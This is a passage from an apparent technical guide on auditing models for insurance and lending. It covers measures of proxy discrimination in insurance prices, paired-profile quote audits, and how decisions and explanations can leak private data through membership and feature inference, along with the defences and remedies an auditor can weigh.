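An insurer that ignores sex charges drivers of each car type their average claims, which are 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 400 = €580 for type 1 and 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 300 = €320 for type 0. Type 1 drivers therefore pay €260 more, although type 1 adds only €100 to expected claims for a driver of either sex. The other €160 arises because 90% of type 1 drivers are men, compared with 10% of type 0 drivers, and men's expected claims are €200 higher than women's in the same type of car.

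Lindholm and colleagues remove the €160 by giving every customer the same mix of men and women:

$$h(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d)$$

As before, $\mu(x,d)$ is the expected cost of a customer with rating factors $x$ and protected attribute $d$. $P(d)$ is the group's share of the whole portfolio. The price that ignores sex instead weights the expected costs by $P(d \mid x)$, the group's share among people with the same rating factors. With half the weight on each sex, the price is €500 for car type 1 and €400 for car type 0. These prices also form the partial dependence curve for car type in a model that includes sex.

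The insurer can quote this price without knowing a customer's sex, but it needs data on sex to estimate the costs in the table. That is a serious obstacle for attributes such as ethnicity, which many insurers don't record. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by the same team, describes a neural network that can learn the costs when the insurer has recorded the attribute for only some policies. The network can't help if a combination never occurs in the data. If only men drove type 1, the insurer couldn't estimate what women cost to insure in that car, and would have to drop car type or make an assumption it couldn't check.

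The new prices are also less accurate. In the example, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a driver's price and expected claims rises from €60 to €100. Total income stays the same here, but it can change when the protected attribute affects costs more for some customers than for others. In an invented health portfolio from Lindholm and colleagues, discrimination-free prices cover only 110.77 of 112 claims. Women make up 44.8% of that portfolio, and raising their weight in the formula to 48.3% closes the shortfall.

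### Why the groups still pay different prices

Under the discrimination-free prices, men pay 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 400 = €490 on average and women pay €410. This €80 gap is smaller than the €208 gap under the prices that ignore sex, and it remains because men more often drive the car type that costs more to insure for both sexes.

Removing proxy discrimination can widen the gap between the average prices that men and women pay. Suppose women drove 90% of type 1 cars and 10% of type 0 cars, with the same expected claims as before. An insurer that ignored sex would charge €420 for type 1 and €480 for type 0, even though type 1 is riskier. Men would pay €48 more than women on average. The discrimination-free prices would still be €500 for type 1 and €400 for type 0, so women would pay €80 more than men on average, although their expected claims are €120 lower.

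Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) show in *What is fair?* that a price can have the same distribution in every group and still involve proxy discrimination. An auditor therefore has to test for both proxy discrimination and price differences between groups.

A rating factor can reveal a protected attribute without causing proxy discrimination if the attribute adds nothing to the prediction of claims. For example, if data from a driver's car predicted claims so well that knowing the driver's sex didn't improve the prediction, an insurer could ignore sex without causing proxy discrimination, even if the data revealed it.

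### Measuring how much proxying a price contains

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, turn this idea into a number that an auditor can calculate for any set of prices, without knowing how the insurer produced them. They count a price as free of proxy discrimination if it equals a fixed charge plus a weighted sum of the group costs $\mu(x,d)$, with the same weights for every customer. The weights can't be negative or add up to more than 1. They may add up to less because a flat price, which treats everyone alike, can't discriminate by proxy. The measure is the squared distance from the actual prices $\pi$ to the nearest prices of this kind, as a share of the total variance in prices:

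$$\mathrm{PD}(\pi) = \frac{\min_{c,\,v}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\pi(X) - c - \sum_d v_d\,\mu(X,d)\big)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi(X))}$$

In the original example, the permitted prices nearest to €580 and €320 are €500 and €400, each €80 away. The actual prices are each €130 from their average of €450. PD is therefore 80² / 130², or 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The auditor still needs claims data as well as prices to work out the cost of each group. PD can also miss proxy discrimination. Suppose women drove 60% of type 1 cars and 40% of type 0 cars. Ignoring sex would give prices of €480 and €420, a difference of €60 instead of the €100 that car type justifies. The model has used car type to infer sex, but PD is zero because a mixture of a flat price and the discrimination-free price gives the same result. Lindholm and colleagues suggest a stricter version for cases where the auditor knows that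 the insurer simply charges average claims. This version allows no fixed charge, requires the weights to add up to exactly 1, and gives 0.44 here.

The companion measure for differences between groups is the share of price variance explained by differences between the groups' average prices. In the original example, the correction cuts the gap between those averages from €208 to €80, but the measure stays at 0.64 because the overall spread of prices shrinks in proportion. An auditor who reported only this measure would miss the improvement, so the report should also give the gap in money.

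To find which inputs are responsible for proxy discrimination, the auditor subtracts the nearest permitted price from each customer's actual price and uses Shapley values to divide the variance of the difference among the inputs. If car type is the only rating factor, it receives all of the variance. If the insurer also charged for mileage, and mileage was unrelated to sex and car type and a given mileage added the same cost for every customer, mileage's share would be zero however much it affected premiums.

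Lindholm and colleagues applied the measures to a real motor portfolio from around 2000, with 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims. The insurer had recorded customers' ethnicity in five coded groups but had not used it for pricing. One group had about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the others. The researchers fitted their own model without ethnicity. Its prices had a PD of 0.00277, which means the typical distance from the nearest permitted price was about 5% of the typical spread in prices.

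The average effect was small, but it was concentrated among drivers aged around 20 in the group with the most claims. One rating factor, whose name the insurer kept confidential, contributed most. About 17% of that group shared one value of this factor, compared with less than 2% of every other group. An auditor who looked only at the portfolio total would probably have missed this effect.

The negative Shapley values for two rating factors are more likely to be approximation errors than evidence that these factors reduce proxy discrimination, which is how the paper interprets them. Exact values of this kind can't be negative, because learning another input never reduces the share of variance that the known inputs explain.

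### Regression tests and Colorado's missing results

A simpler test compares two regressions of claims on the rating factors, one without the protected attribute and one with it. If a factor's effect shrinks when the auditor adds the protected attribute, the factor was partly a proxy for that attribute. In the example, type 1 adds €260 in the first regression and €100 in the second, and the €160 drop is the proxy effect. Huang and Hooker find this logic in Colorado's draft testing rules and in a 2007 federal study of whether credit-based insurance scores are a proxy for race.

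The regression test depends heavily on accurate group labels. Suppose the auditor has to infer each driver's sex and is wrong for a random one in five. Adding the inferred sex to the regression would lower the effect of type 1 only from €260 to €233, so the test would detect €27 of proxying instead of €160. Car type identifies a driver's sex correctly 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the auditor's labels, so it still acts as a proxy for sex in the second regression. Xin and colleagues examine this kind of distortion for inferred race.

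Whether a test finds proxy discrimination can also depend on the formula used for the margin of error. Huang and Hooker tested 34 car insurers in Illinois, using public data on premiums by postcode. With the usual formula, they found no significant proxy discrimination at any company. With a corrected formula, they flagged 16 in their paper, though UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, reporting on a talk by Huang, says that all 34 showed an effect. Huang presented the results as an illustration of the method. Because the data consist of neighbourhood averages and inferred demographics, the results are weak evidence about any particular insurer.

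Colorado's draft rules for life insurers could have produced better evidence, but the state hasn't adopted them. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* includes tests of approvals, premiums and individual variables. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that a bulletin reissued on 10 June 2026 still excuses life, car and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until the state adopts testing rules. Colorado doesn't appear to have published test results for any insurer.

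### Sending invented drivers to Italian insurers

Outsiders can audit prices without an insurer's cooperation by requesting quotes for invented customers. Fabris, Carletti and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, did this on a popular comparison website, changing only a driver's sex or birthplace. Both directly affected the quotes. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos could pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The researchers also requested quotes on one company's own website, which confirmed that the differences weren't just an effect of the comparison site.

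Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries, up from 2,160. They also submitted pairs of identical profiles to measure how much quotes varied for reasons unrelated to the profile.

| Drivers compared | Pairs whose cheapest quotes were within €5 | Median difference, cheapest quote | Median difference, average of five cheapest |
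|---|---|---|---|
| Identical profiles | 98% | €0 | €0 |
| Women against men | 89% | €0 | €0 |
| Born in Rome against Milan | 25% | €8 | €2 |
| Born in Naples against Milan | 10% | €29 | €113 |
| Born in China against Milan | 10% | €103 | €128 |
| Born in Morocco against Milan | 0% | €125 | €252 |
| Living in Naples against Milan | 31% | €147 | €278 |

The identical pairs make the birthplace result hard to dismiss as noise. EU rules bar surcharges based on nationality, and birthplace is a close proxy for it. Italy's insurance regulator had already found evidence of pricing by nationality in 2012, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*.

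The result for sex is less clear. The median difference was zero, but for the average of the five cheapest quotes, the middle 90% of differences ran from €61 in women's favour to €128 against them. Some insurers may still vary their prices by sex, in both directions, but the comparison also depends on which companies offered a quote. One company made fewer offers to drivers born in Morocco, so an auditor should record missing quotes as well as prices.

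Rondina and colleagues question the higher prices in Naples because Milan has more road accidents and a higher death rate. That comparison can't show whether the higher prices are justified, because premiums depend on the number and cost of claims per insured car. The audit had no claims data, and it covered only one website.

Tests with paired profiles detect direct use of an attribute but not the kind of proxying in the car-type example. If an auditor changed the driver's sex on the invented insurer's form, the type 1 price would stay at €580 and the insurer would pass the test. The auditor would need the insurer's claims data to detect the €160.

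### How closely should prices follow risk?

Insurers usually define fairness as charging the same price for the same risk, as US insurance law does. *Disparate Impact Testing*, by the reinsurer Gen Re, defends that standard. *Matching Rate to Risk* (2021), by the US insurers' trade association NAMIC, contrasts it with the view that everyone should pay the same or pay according to their means.

The insurers' best practical argument against requiring discrimination-free prices is competition. If one insurer adopts the discrimination-free prices of €500 and €400 while a rival keeps charging €580 and €320, type 0 drivers will move to the rival. The first insurer will keep the type 1 drivers, who pay €500 and cost €580 on average, so it will lose €80 on each. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge this risk, known as adverse selection. It supports applying any such rule to all insurers at once more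 strongly than it supports having no rule.

Consumer advocates object that many rating factors have little to do with how people drive. InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* cites figures from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, showing that drivers with excellent credit paid an average of $592 a year for basic car insurance, while those with poor credit paid $1,020, even with a perfect driving record. These figures show how heavily insurers weigh credit, but deciding whether that weight is fair also requires evidence on whether credit predicts claims within each racial group.

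The guidance document *Artificial intelligence and discrimination in insurance pricing and underwriting* (2022) takes a position between the two. It tells insurers to make sure any indirect discrimination in their prices is reasonable, and warns that using a factor with no clear and intuitive relationship to risk may not be reasonable.

The law does not necessarily require discrimination-free prices, and Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that their definitions match any country's law. Under the interpretation in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026), the EU ban on pricing by sex still allows rating factors that are correlated with sex, so the invented insurer could lawfully charge €580 and €320.

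Colorado's statute is harder to apply because it forbids a disadvantage that exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice. In the original example, men pay €208 more than women on average when the insurer ignores sex. The insurer could reply that men's expected claims are €280 higher, so if anything they pay too little. A critic could answer that only €80 of the gap comes from the cars men drive, and that the other €128 comes from guessing their sex. Both calculations are correct, and the statute doesn't specify which comparison to use. An auditor should report all these figures and leave the choice to the regulator or the court.

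## Finding privacy leakage in decisions and explanations

A model can treat every group fairly and still disclose private facts about individuals. An auditor should test separately for three kinds of disclosure, because they expose different people and need different remedies:

- A decision reveals a private fact about the applicant, even if the lender never explains it.
- An explanation reveals the applicant's inputs, or a protected attribute such as sex.
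- An explanation reveals whose records the lender used to train the model.

A refusal letter that mentions clinic payments can leak private information if a landlord, employer, software supplier, thief or anyone else besides the applicant sees it or hears the outcome. The letter doesn't leak anything to applicants, because they already know their own income and medical spending.

### What a decision reveals

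The framework that Sonna and colleagues published in November 2025 deals with decisions. Let $x_O$ be the open inputs of applicant $x$, $x_s$ the sensitive input and $\Delta$ the decision rule, which the observer knows. The decision is safe if

$$\exists x' \in X:\quad x'_O = x_O,\quad x'_s \neq x_s,\quad \Delta(x') = \Delta(x)$$

The other possible applicant, $x'$, "shields" the real one by looking the same to the observer without having the sensitive fact.

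Suppose a landlord knows a tenant's income and payment record, and hears that the invented lender refused the tenant a loan:

| Income | Payment record | Decision without clinic payments | Decision with clinic payments | What a refusal reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Late payment | Refuse | Refuse | Nothing about clinic payments |
| Good | Late payment | Approve | Refuse | The tenant has clinic payments |
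| Low | Clean | Approve | Refuse | The tenant has clinic payments |
| Good | Clean | Approve | Approve | (The lender never refuses these applicants) |

The landlord can infer the clinic payments from a refusal when exactly one of the other two inputs is favourable. When both are unfavourable, the lender would refuse the tenant with or without clinic payments, so the landlord's estimate of the chance of clinic payments stays at 20%.

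A landlord who knows only that a refused tenant has a good income can infer that the tenant's file shows both a late payment and clinic payments, because only one of the four possible files with a good income leads to a refusal.

### Searching a whole model for leaks

Checking every possible applicant takes too long for a large model. Sonna and colleagues shorten the search with a theorem that links leakage to abductive explanations, the minimal sets of facts that guarantee a decision. The decision about an applicant is safe exactly when there is an explanation that

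- guarantees the same decision,
- includes only open facts that are true of the applicant, and
- leaves out the sensitive fact.

The explanation can include false private details, because the observer can't check them. The applicant whom the lender refuses at 0.40 has a low income, a clean record and clinic payments. Suppose the landlord knows only the income. The explanation could then be "low income and a late payment", a combination that guarantees a refusal. The applicant has no late payment, but the landlord can't rule one out, so the clinic payments stay private.

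The proof has two directions. If such an explanation exists, someone with the applicant's open inputs and the explanation's private facts, but without the sensitive fact, is guaranteed the same decision, so this person is a shield. Conversely, if a shield exists, every explanation of the shield's decision contains only facts that are true of the shield, so none can include the sensitive fact.

The search over a whole model runs as follows:

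1. Pick a possible applicant who has the sensitive fact.
2. Ask a solver for a shield. If there is none, stop and report a leak.
3. If there is one, find an explanation of the shield's decision.
4. Set aside everyone who matches the open facts in that explanation and got the same decision, because the same explanation protects all of them.
5. Repeat until nobody is left.

The paper's pseudocode omits the words "and got the same decision" from step 4, although its definition of the protected group includes them. Suppose the landlord knows only incomes, and the search starts with an approved applicant who has a good income, a clean record and clinic payments. "Good income and a clean record" explains the approval, so the pseudocode would set aside everyone with a good income, including the refused applicant whose clinic payments leak. The search would then report that the model is safe. An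 auditor who writes this software should restore the condition.

Even the shortened search can be slow. Sonna and colleagues prove that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. It is hard because the software must find an applicant for whom *every* look-alike with the same decision shares the sensitive fact, which requires a search inside a search. Their worst-case estimate is $|D| \times 2^{2+|V_O|}$ steps, where $|D|$ is the number of possible decisions and $|V_O|$ is the number of open inputs. With two possible decisions, this grows from 256 steps for 5 open inputs to 8.6 billion for 30.

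Sonna and colleagues tried the search on three models trained on the German credit data. They treated age, gender, job, housing and account balance as open, and savings, loan amount, loan length, loan purpose and marital status as private. The sensitive fact was that the loan was not for a car.

| Model | Accuracy | Leak found | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 74% | No | 9.71 seconds |
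| Logistic regression | 71% | No | 0.11 seconds |
| Classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent | 72% | Yes | 0.09 seconds |

The test shows that the search can run on small models with ten yes-or-no inputs. It is weak evidence about lenders' models, which can have hundreds of inputs, many of them amounts of money. If the software has the same omission as the pseudocode, the two clean results could also be wrong.

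### When an observer is almost certain

The definition of safety requires only one possible shield, however unlikely. Suppose the invented lender also refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, which 1 in 1,000 applicants have and the landlord can't see. A tenant with a good income and a late payment is now safe by the definition, because the lender would also refuse a bankrupt applicant without clinic payments. But 16.9% of applicants with this income and record have clinic payments, so after a refusal the probability is

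$$\frac{0.169}{0.169 + 0.831 \times 0.001} = 99.5\%$$

The landlord has learned almost as much as before, and the audit reports no leak.

The assumption that inputs are independent causes a related error. Suppose the landlord can see a medical-spending flag that is 1 exactly when the tenant has clinic payments. The software would accept an applicant with the flag but no clinic payments as a shield, although no such person can exist. The assumption also leaves out proxies. Under the lender's original rule, the refusal raises the probability that this tenant has a disability from 17% to 51%.

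An auditor can cover these gaps by finding what share of past applicants with the same open inputs had the sensitive fact, then finding the share among only those who also received the same decision. A rise from 17% to 99.5% is a serious leak even if a shield exists. This comparison becomes unreliable when the observer knows many details, because few past applicants match all of them.

We can reasonably assume that the observer knows the rule, because explanations can help outsiders rebuild it. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, an attack used 1,000 queries that returned counterfactual explanations to copy a model trained on US census data, and the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. A later attack recovered decision trees exactly.

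### Reading an applicant's file from an explanation

An explanation can reveal private facts even when the decision doesn't. Consider an applicant with a low income, a late payment and clinic payments. The refusal tells the landlord nothing about the clinic payments, but a report of the Shapley values does. Anyone who knows the lender's weight for clinic payments (−0.25) and their average (0.18) can work backwards from the contribution of −0.205:

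$$Z = \frac{-0.205}{-0.25} + 0.18 = 1$$

The sign alone would be enough, because the contribution is negative for people with clinic payments and positive for everyone else.

With more complicated models, an attacker can't recover the inputs exactly but can learn to estimate them. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) sent files of their own to explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They used the results to train a model that predicts inputs from Shapley values, then applied it to other people's explanation reports. With 100 queries, the estimates were off by about 10% of each input's range on average. This attack requires sample data resembling the applicants' files.

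A second attack, which requires no such data, recovers only some of the inputs. With 100 queries, it produced estimates for these shares of the inputs:

| Data | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-card customers | 59% | 47% |
| Insurance customers | 95% | 30% |

Boosted trees were harder to attack because their outputs change in many small jumps. On census data, the average error of the first attack was 0.077 with Shapley values but 0.188 with LIME, hardly better than the 0.193 from random guessing. Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values, so the result doesn't show that LIME is safe against other attacks.

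### Inferring race and sex

An attacker might want to learn a protected attribute that isn't in the report. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained neural networks on four public datasets and explained the networks' predictions with four methods. They then trained a second model to predict people's race and sex from the explanations, using a separate sample of people whose race and sex they knew.

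Duddu and Boutet measured the attack's success by its F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members it identifies with the share of its guesses that are right. The scores averaged 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex when the original model used those attributes as inputs, and 0.83 and 0.77 when it didn't. They concluded that leaving the attributes out doesn't protect them, and that explanations reveal more than predictions do.

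The evidence for leakage is good when the attribute is an input. On criminal-justice records, for example, the attack scored at least 0.95 for both race and sex. It is much weaker for the case that matters to most lenders, where the model excludes the attribute. An attacker can get a high F1 score by guessing the commoner group for everyone. If that group makes up a share $p$ of the people, the score is

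$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The larger sex group probably makes up about 60% of the credit-card data, judging by the precision and recall figures. Guessing that group for everyone would score 0.75. The attack on explanations scored between 0.72 and 0.74, and an earlier attack that used only the model's predictions scored 0.75. The explanations therefore gave the attacker no measurable advantage in inferring sex on this dataset.

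An auditor should therefore compare three figures: the attack's success with the explanation, its success with only the decision or score, and the success of guessing from group sizes. Oksuz and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because many published attacks change several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the explanation contributed. At the invented lender, the explanation's contribution depends on what the observer already knows. Each of the eight possible files has a different score, so an observer who knows the formula and the exact score can work out all three inputs without an explanation. An explanation adds a lot for an observer who has been told only that the application was refused.

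### Finding out whose records trained the model

Membership in the training data can itself be a private fact, for example if a lender trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on their debts.

Membership inference attacks can detect privacy leakage because training fits a model more closely to the records it has seen. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) starts from the idea that training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records. A small change to one of those records then has little effect on the prediction, so explanations based on small changes give the features small contributions of similar size. The paper's attack labels a record as training data if these contributions vary little from feature to feature.

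They ran the attack on samples in which half the records were training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It succeeded on shopping records and Texas hospital records, but did no better than guessing on census income data and a second set of hospital records. The difference fits how closely the models had memorised their data:

| Data | Inputs | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the attack work? |
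|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Diabetic hospital patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census income | 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

A large drop in accuracy on new records is therefore a useful warning sign of privacy leakage. The invented lender's model is almost immune to leakage because its three inputs allow only eight different files, and everyone with the same file gets the same explanation.

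Counterfactual explanations can also reveal whether an applicant's record was in the training data, since the size of the change needed to reverse a decision indicates how far the applicant is from the decision boundary. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) tested this with three ways of generating counterfactuals. The best attack on home-equity credit records had an AUC of 0.679. When set to wrongly flag 1% of records outside the training data, it correctly identified 5.1% of the training records. Results on census and hospital data were close to guessing.

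How worrying 5.1% is depends on what share of the people the attacker checks were in the training data. If half were, 84% of the people flagged would really have been in it, compared with 5% if only 1 in 100 were. The attack worked because training records were closer to their counterfactuals than other records were, whereas the theory predicts that they would be farther away. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the software, in generating realistic files, tends to produce ones that resemble training records. An attacker would have to know in advance that training records would be closer.

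LIME explanations can reveal whether a person's record was in a model's training data, although Shokri and colleagues had earlier found no such leakage in small experiments on two datasets. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, 2026) used LIME's simple formula to estimate an applicant's distance from the decision boundary. Its attack reached success rates of up to 0.95 with one query per person, after calibration on about 30 records. The 0.95 is a best case, so it isn't an estimate of the risk for a typical credit model. But an auditor can no longer treat LIME as safe just because one kind of attack failed.

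In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) trained a boosted-tree fraud model and deliberately let it memorise its training data. An attack that used the model's Shapley values to infer whether a record was in that data was right 61.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The attacker could learn from thousands of records already correctly labelled as in or out of the training data, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what an outsider could do.

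Some explanations disclose training records directly. A lender might explain a refusal by showing the most similar approved customer, or the past records that most influenced the prediction. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire dataset from explanations that showed influential records, when those records had many inputs. An auditor should check whether any record the lender shows to applicants belongs to a real person.

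### Why minorities and unusual applicants are more exposed

If an observer knows applicants' incomes and payment records, the invented lender's decisions expose the clinic payments of 25% of applicants with a disability but only 4.6% of other applicants, mainly because applicants with a disability are five times as likely to have such payments. A rule that penalises a private fact exposes the people who have it, so using a proxy for a protected attribute as an input also tends to expose private facts more often in one group than another.

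Membership inference affects minorities for a different reason. If thousands of training records resemble each other, removing one hardly changes the model. But if a record is unusual, the model has few similar records to learn from, so it may fit that record closely and behave differently than it would have without it. Ferry and colleagues add that the records of outliers, and of minority-group members whose outcomes are hard to predict, are more likely to appear in explanations. The evidence from Shokri and colleagues also concerns explanations that return training records, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be for a lender that uses Shapley values.

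Average success rates can hide privacy leakage. An attack that identifies 1% of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else is right 50.5% of the time, which looks harmless. The auditor should instead fix a low rate of false alarms, such as 1%, and report how many training records the attack finds in each group. This requires large samples, because a 1% false alarm rate is only two people if the auditor tests 200 people from a small group who were not in the training data.

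### Deciding which data the lender needs

The importance rankings that help a lender spot unnecessary inputs also indicate which inputs explanations are most likely to reveal. When Luo and colleagues tested their attack on credit-card data, its average error was 0.064 in reconstructing the input most strongly correlated with the model's output and 0.281 for one of the least correlated inputs. Sensitive inputs near the top of the ranking therefore leak most easily, and they are also the ones the lender has most reason to keep.

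A sensitive input's low rank doesn't prove that it leaks little. Suppose the lender deducted 0.50 for payments to an addiction clinic, which 1 in 1,000 applicants make. The average absolute contribution would be 0.001, compared with 0.074 for clinic payments in general. The lender otherwise approves everyone with a good income and a clean record, so refusing such an applicant would reveal their addiction treatment with certainty. For sensitive inputs, the auditor should check the largest contribution as well as the average.

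When a lender retrains the model without a sensitive input during a data-minimisation review, it should compare leakage as well as accuracy before and after. It should drop the input if accuracy barely changes, and look for a less revealing substitute if accuracy falls noticeably.

The total of all regular outgoings might be a substitute for clinic payments. The lender could then truthfully give "high regular outgoings" as a reason, and a landlord who read it would not learn what the money was for. The total still needs testing as a proxy, since people with high medical costs would tend to have high totals.

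### What the defences cost applicants

A lender that keeps a sensitive input in its model can try to limit what its explanations reveal. The usual defences protect different people, and some remove information that applicants are legally entitled to.

| Defence | Whom it can protect | What it costs the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer or coarser reasons | The applicant, from others who see the explanation | A real reason may be missing or too vague to check |
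| Noise added to explanations | The applicant, and people in the training data | The stated reasons may be wrong |
| Noise added during training | People in the training data | Less accurate decisions, and possibly larger changes needed for approval |
| Fewer recipients | The applicant, from people who would otherwise see the explanation | Little, if the applicant still gets full reasons and may share them |

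**Fewer or coarser reasons**

Luo and colleagues rounded Shapley values to five, ten or twenty levels, but this barely weakened their stronger attack. Releasing Shapley values only for the most important inputs hid the other inputs but left the most important ones as exposed as before. At the invented lender, a list of reasons without numbers would still reveal the clinic payments if it included them.

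A lender could leave clinic payments out of its explanations. The applicant refused at 0.45 would have got the loan with a clean payment record, so a counterfactual explanation could mention only the late payment. That explanation would be true and useful, but the applicant would not learn that medical spending had counted against them, so they could not challenge it. In a US refusal notice, the omission would also be unlawful if clinic payments were a principal reason for the refusal.

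**Noise added to explanations.** For the applicant who scored 0.40, income contributed −0.116 and clinic payments contributed −0.205. If the lender added random Laplace noise with a scale of 0.1 to each contribution, about 30% of such applicants would get a letter that wrongly listed income ahead of clinic payments. An observer's estimate of the probability that the applicant has clinic payments could still rise from 18% to 73%. More noise would protect the applicant better but make the letter less accurate. If the lender drew new noise for each request, an observer could also average it out over repeated requests.

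Published results can make this trade-off look easier than it is. Gul and Homayounvala trained a version of their fraud model across three simulated banks and added noise to its Shapley values. The attack's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 49.8%, and eight of the ten most important inputs stayed in the top ten. But with 1,200 test cases the margin of error is about 3 points, so the attack was already indistinguishable from guessing before they added the noise.

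The noise was also large relative to the contributions. The formula gives a typical disturbance of about 0.67 for each contribution, while no contribution could exceed 0.80 and most of the 40 must have been much smaller. The overall ranking probably survived because it averages many transactions, but a single customer's explanation would have been mostly noise.

*DeepLeak* (2026) tested noise together with two other defences, capping large contributions and hiding some of them. Oksuz and colleagues report that these cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. The tests used images, so a lender would have to repeat them on its own data and check whether individual applicants still get the right reasons.

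**Noise added during training.** Differential privacy can limit how much any one person's record affects the model. Its strength depends on a number $\varepsilon$, with smaller values giving more protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a limit on how often any membership attack based on counterfactuals can be right, when half the records are training data:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}$$

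With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 55%, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 82%. The guarantee covers only people in the training data, so it doesn't stop a landlord from reading a new applicant's clinic payments from an explanation.

This protection makes the model less accurate, so more applicants are wrongly refused. Pawelczyk and colleagues also warn that the noise can move the decision boundary so that some refused applicants need to make larger changes to get approval. When Gul and Homayounvala added noise to their trained trees instead of the explanations, the model did no better than guessing.

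Restricting who sees an explanation is the only one of these defences that leaves the reasons given to the applicant unchanged. The lender can send full reasons to the applicant, give managers group averages, and limit which staff and suppliers can open individual reports. It should also encrypt stored reports and delete them when it no longer needs them. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating the reports as sensitive data because several attacks rely on a shared, intercepted or stolen report.

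The lender can't control who sees the letter once the applicant has it, and shouldn't try, since the applicant may need to show it to an adviser or a court. It can send the decision and the reasons as separate documents, so that an applicant can prove the outcome to a landlord without handing over the reasons. This would not help the tenant with a good income and a late payment, because the refusal alone reveals the clinic payments. To protect that tenant, the lender has to change the decision rule.

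## Acting on the findings

If the invented lender stopped scoring clinic payments, the landlord could no longer infer them from a refusal, and most of the gap between applicants with and without a disability would close. Few findings have such a simple remedy. An audit may also find a mistake in the data, an influential input that the lender has good reason to use, or a gap spread over hundreds of inputs.

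| Finding | Usual decision | What to check before closing it |
|---|---|---|
| A data error, such as a missing-value code treated as an amount | Correct the data, retrain the model and rescore past applicants | Whether people the lender refused would now qualify |
| An influential input with a good justification | Keep it and document why | Evidence that it predicts default within each group |
| A justified input with too much weight | Limit its effect | Decisions as well as scores |
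| An input that the law forbids or the lender can't justify | Remove it | Whether other inputs now do the same job |
| A gap spread over many inputs | Search for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap | Results on data that the search did not use |
| Wrong reasons in refusal notices | Fix the explanation software or the reason codes | A new sample of notices |
| Unlawful decisions or unexplainable refusals, with no quick fix | Suspend the model | Whether the replacement is any better |

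When a company corrects an error in its model, it should also help the people the error has already harmed. Clinic payments were the only reason the invented lender refused a quarter of its applicants with a disability and 4.6% of the others. The lender can find these applicants in its decision log and invite them to apply again.

A lender that decides to keep an input should also record who approved it, the evidence they relied on, the alternatives they rejected and the date of the next review. Without this record, the lender may be unable to explain the choice five years later, when the people who made it have left.

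A lender that suspends a model has to replace it the same day, usually with an older scorecard or loan officers' judgement. Either can also discriminate, so the lender should test the fallback in advance.

### Limiting or removing clinic payments

Suppose the invented lender keeps its cut-off at 0.60 and reduces the deduction for clinic payments:

| Deduction | Gap in average scores | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approval-rate ratio |
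|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (now) | 0.12 | 83.4% | 60.0% | 0.72 |
| 0.125 | 0.07 | 83.4% | 60.0% | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 85.2% | 67.5% | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 88.0% | 85.0% | 0.97 |
| 0 (removed) | 0.02 | 88.0% | 85.0% | 0.97 |

Halving the deduction cuts the score gap from 0.12 to 0.07 but changes no decisions, because nobody's score crosses the cut-off. A manager who saw only the scores would think the repair had nearly halved the problem.

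A deduction of 0.05 leads to the same decisions as removing the input, but removal is the better choice here. Even a small deduction for medical payments probably breaks the US rule on medical information, and a detailed explanation of the score could still reveal the payments.

The ratio of 0.97 also depends on the cut-off. Without clinic payments, the lender would approve 87.4% of applicants instead of 78.7%. If it raised the cut-off to 0.70 to avoid lending that much, it would approve only people with a good income, and the ratio would fall to 0.83.

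The example can't show how removal affects accuracy, because it contains no information about who repays. The lender has never lent to the people it would newly approve, so it doesn't know how many of them would repay. It could find out by approving a random sample of them and tracking defaults. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $2,700, lending to them is profitable as long as fewer than 10% default.

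Retraining a model without an input is also different from removing that input from its formula, because the retrained model can put more weight on related inputs, such as total outgoings, and restore part of the gap between groups. The auditor should therefore repeat the group tests on the retrained model.

### Searching for a model with a smaller gap

When no single input is responsible, the lender can change how it trains the model. One method, reweighing, gives each training record a weight that depends on the person's group $g$ and outcome $y$:

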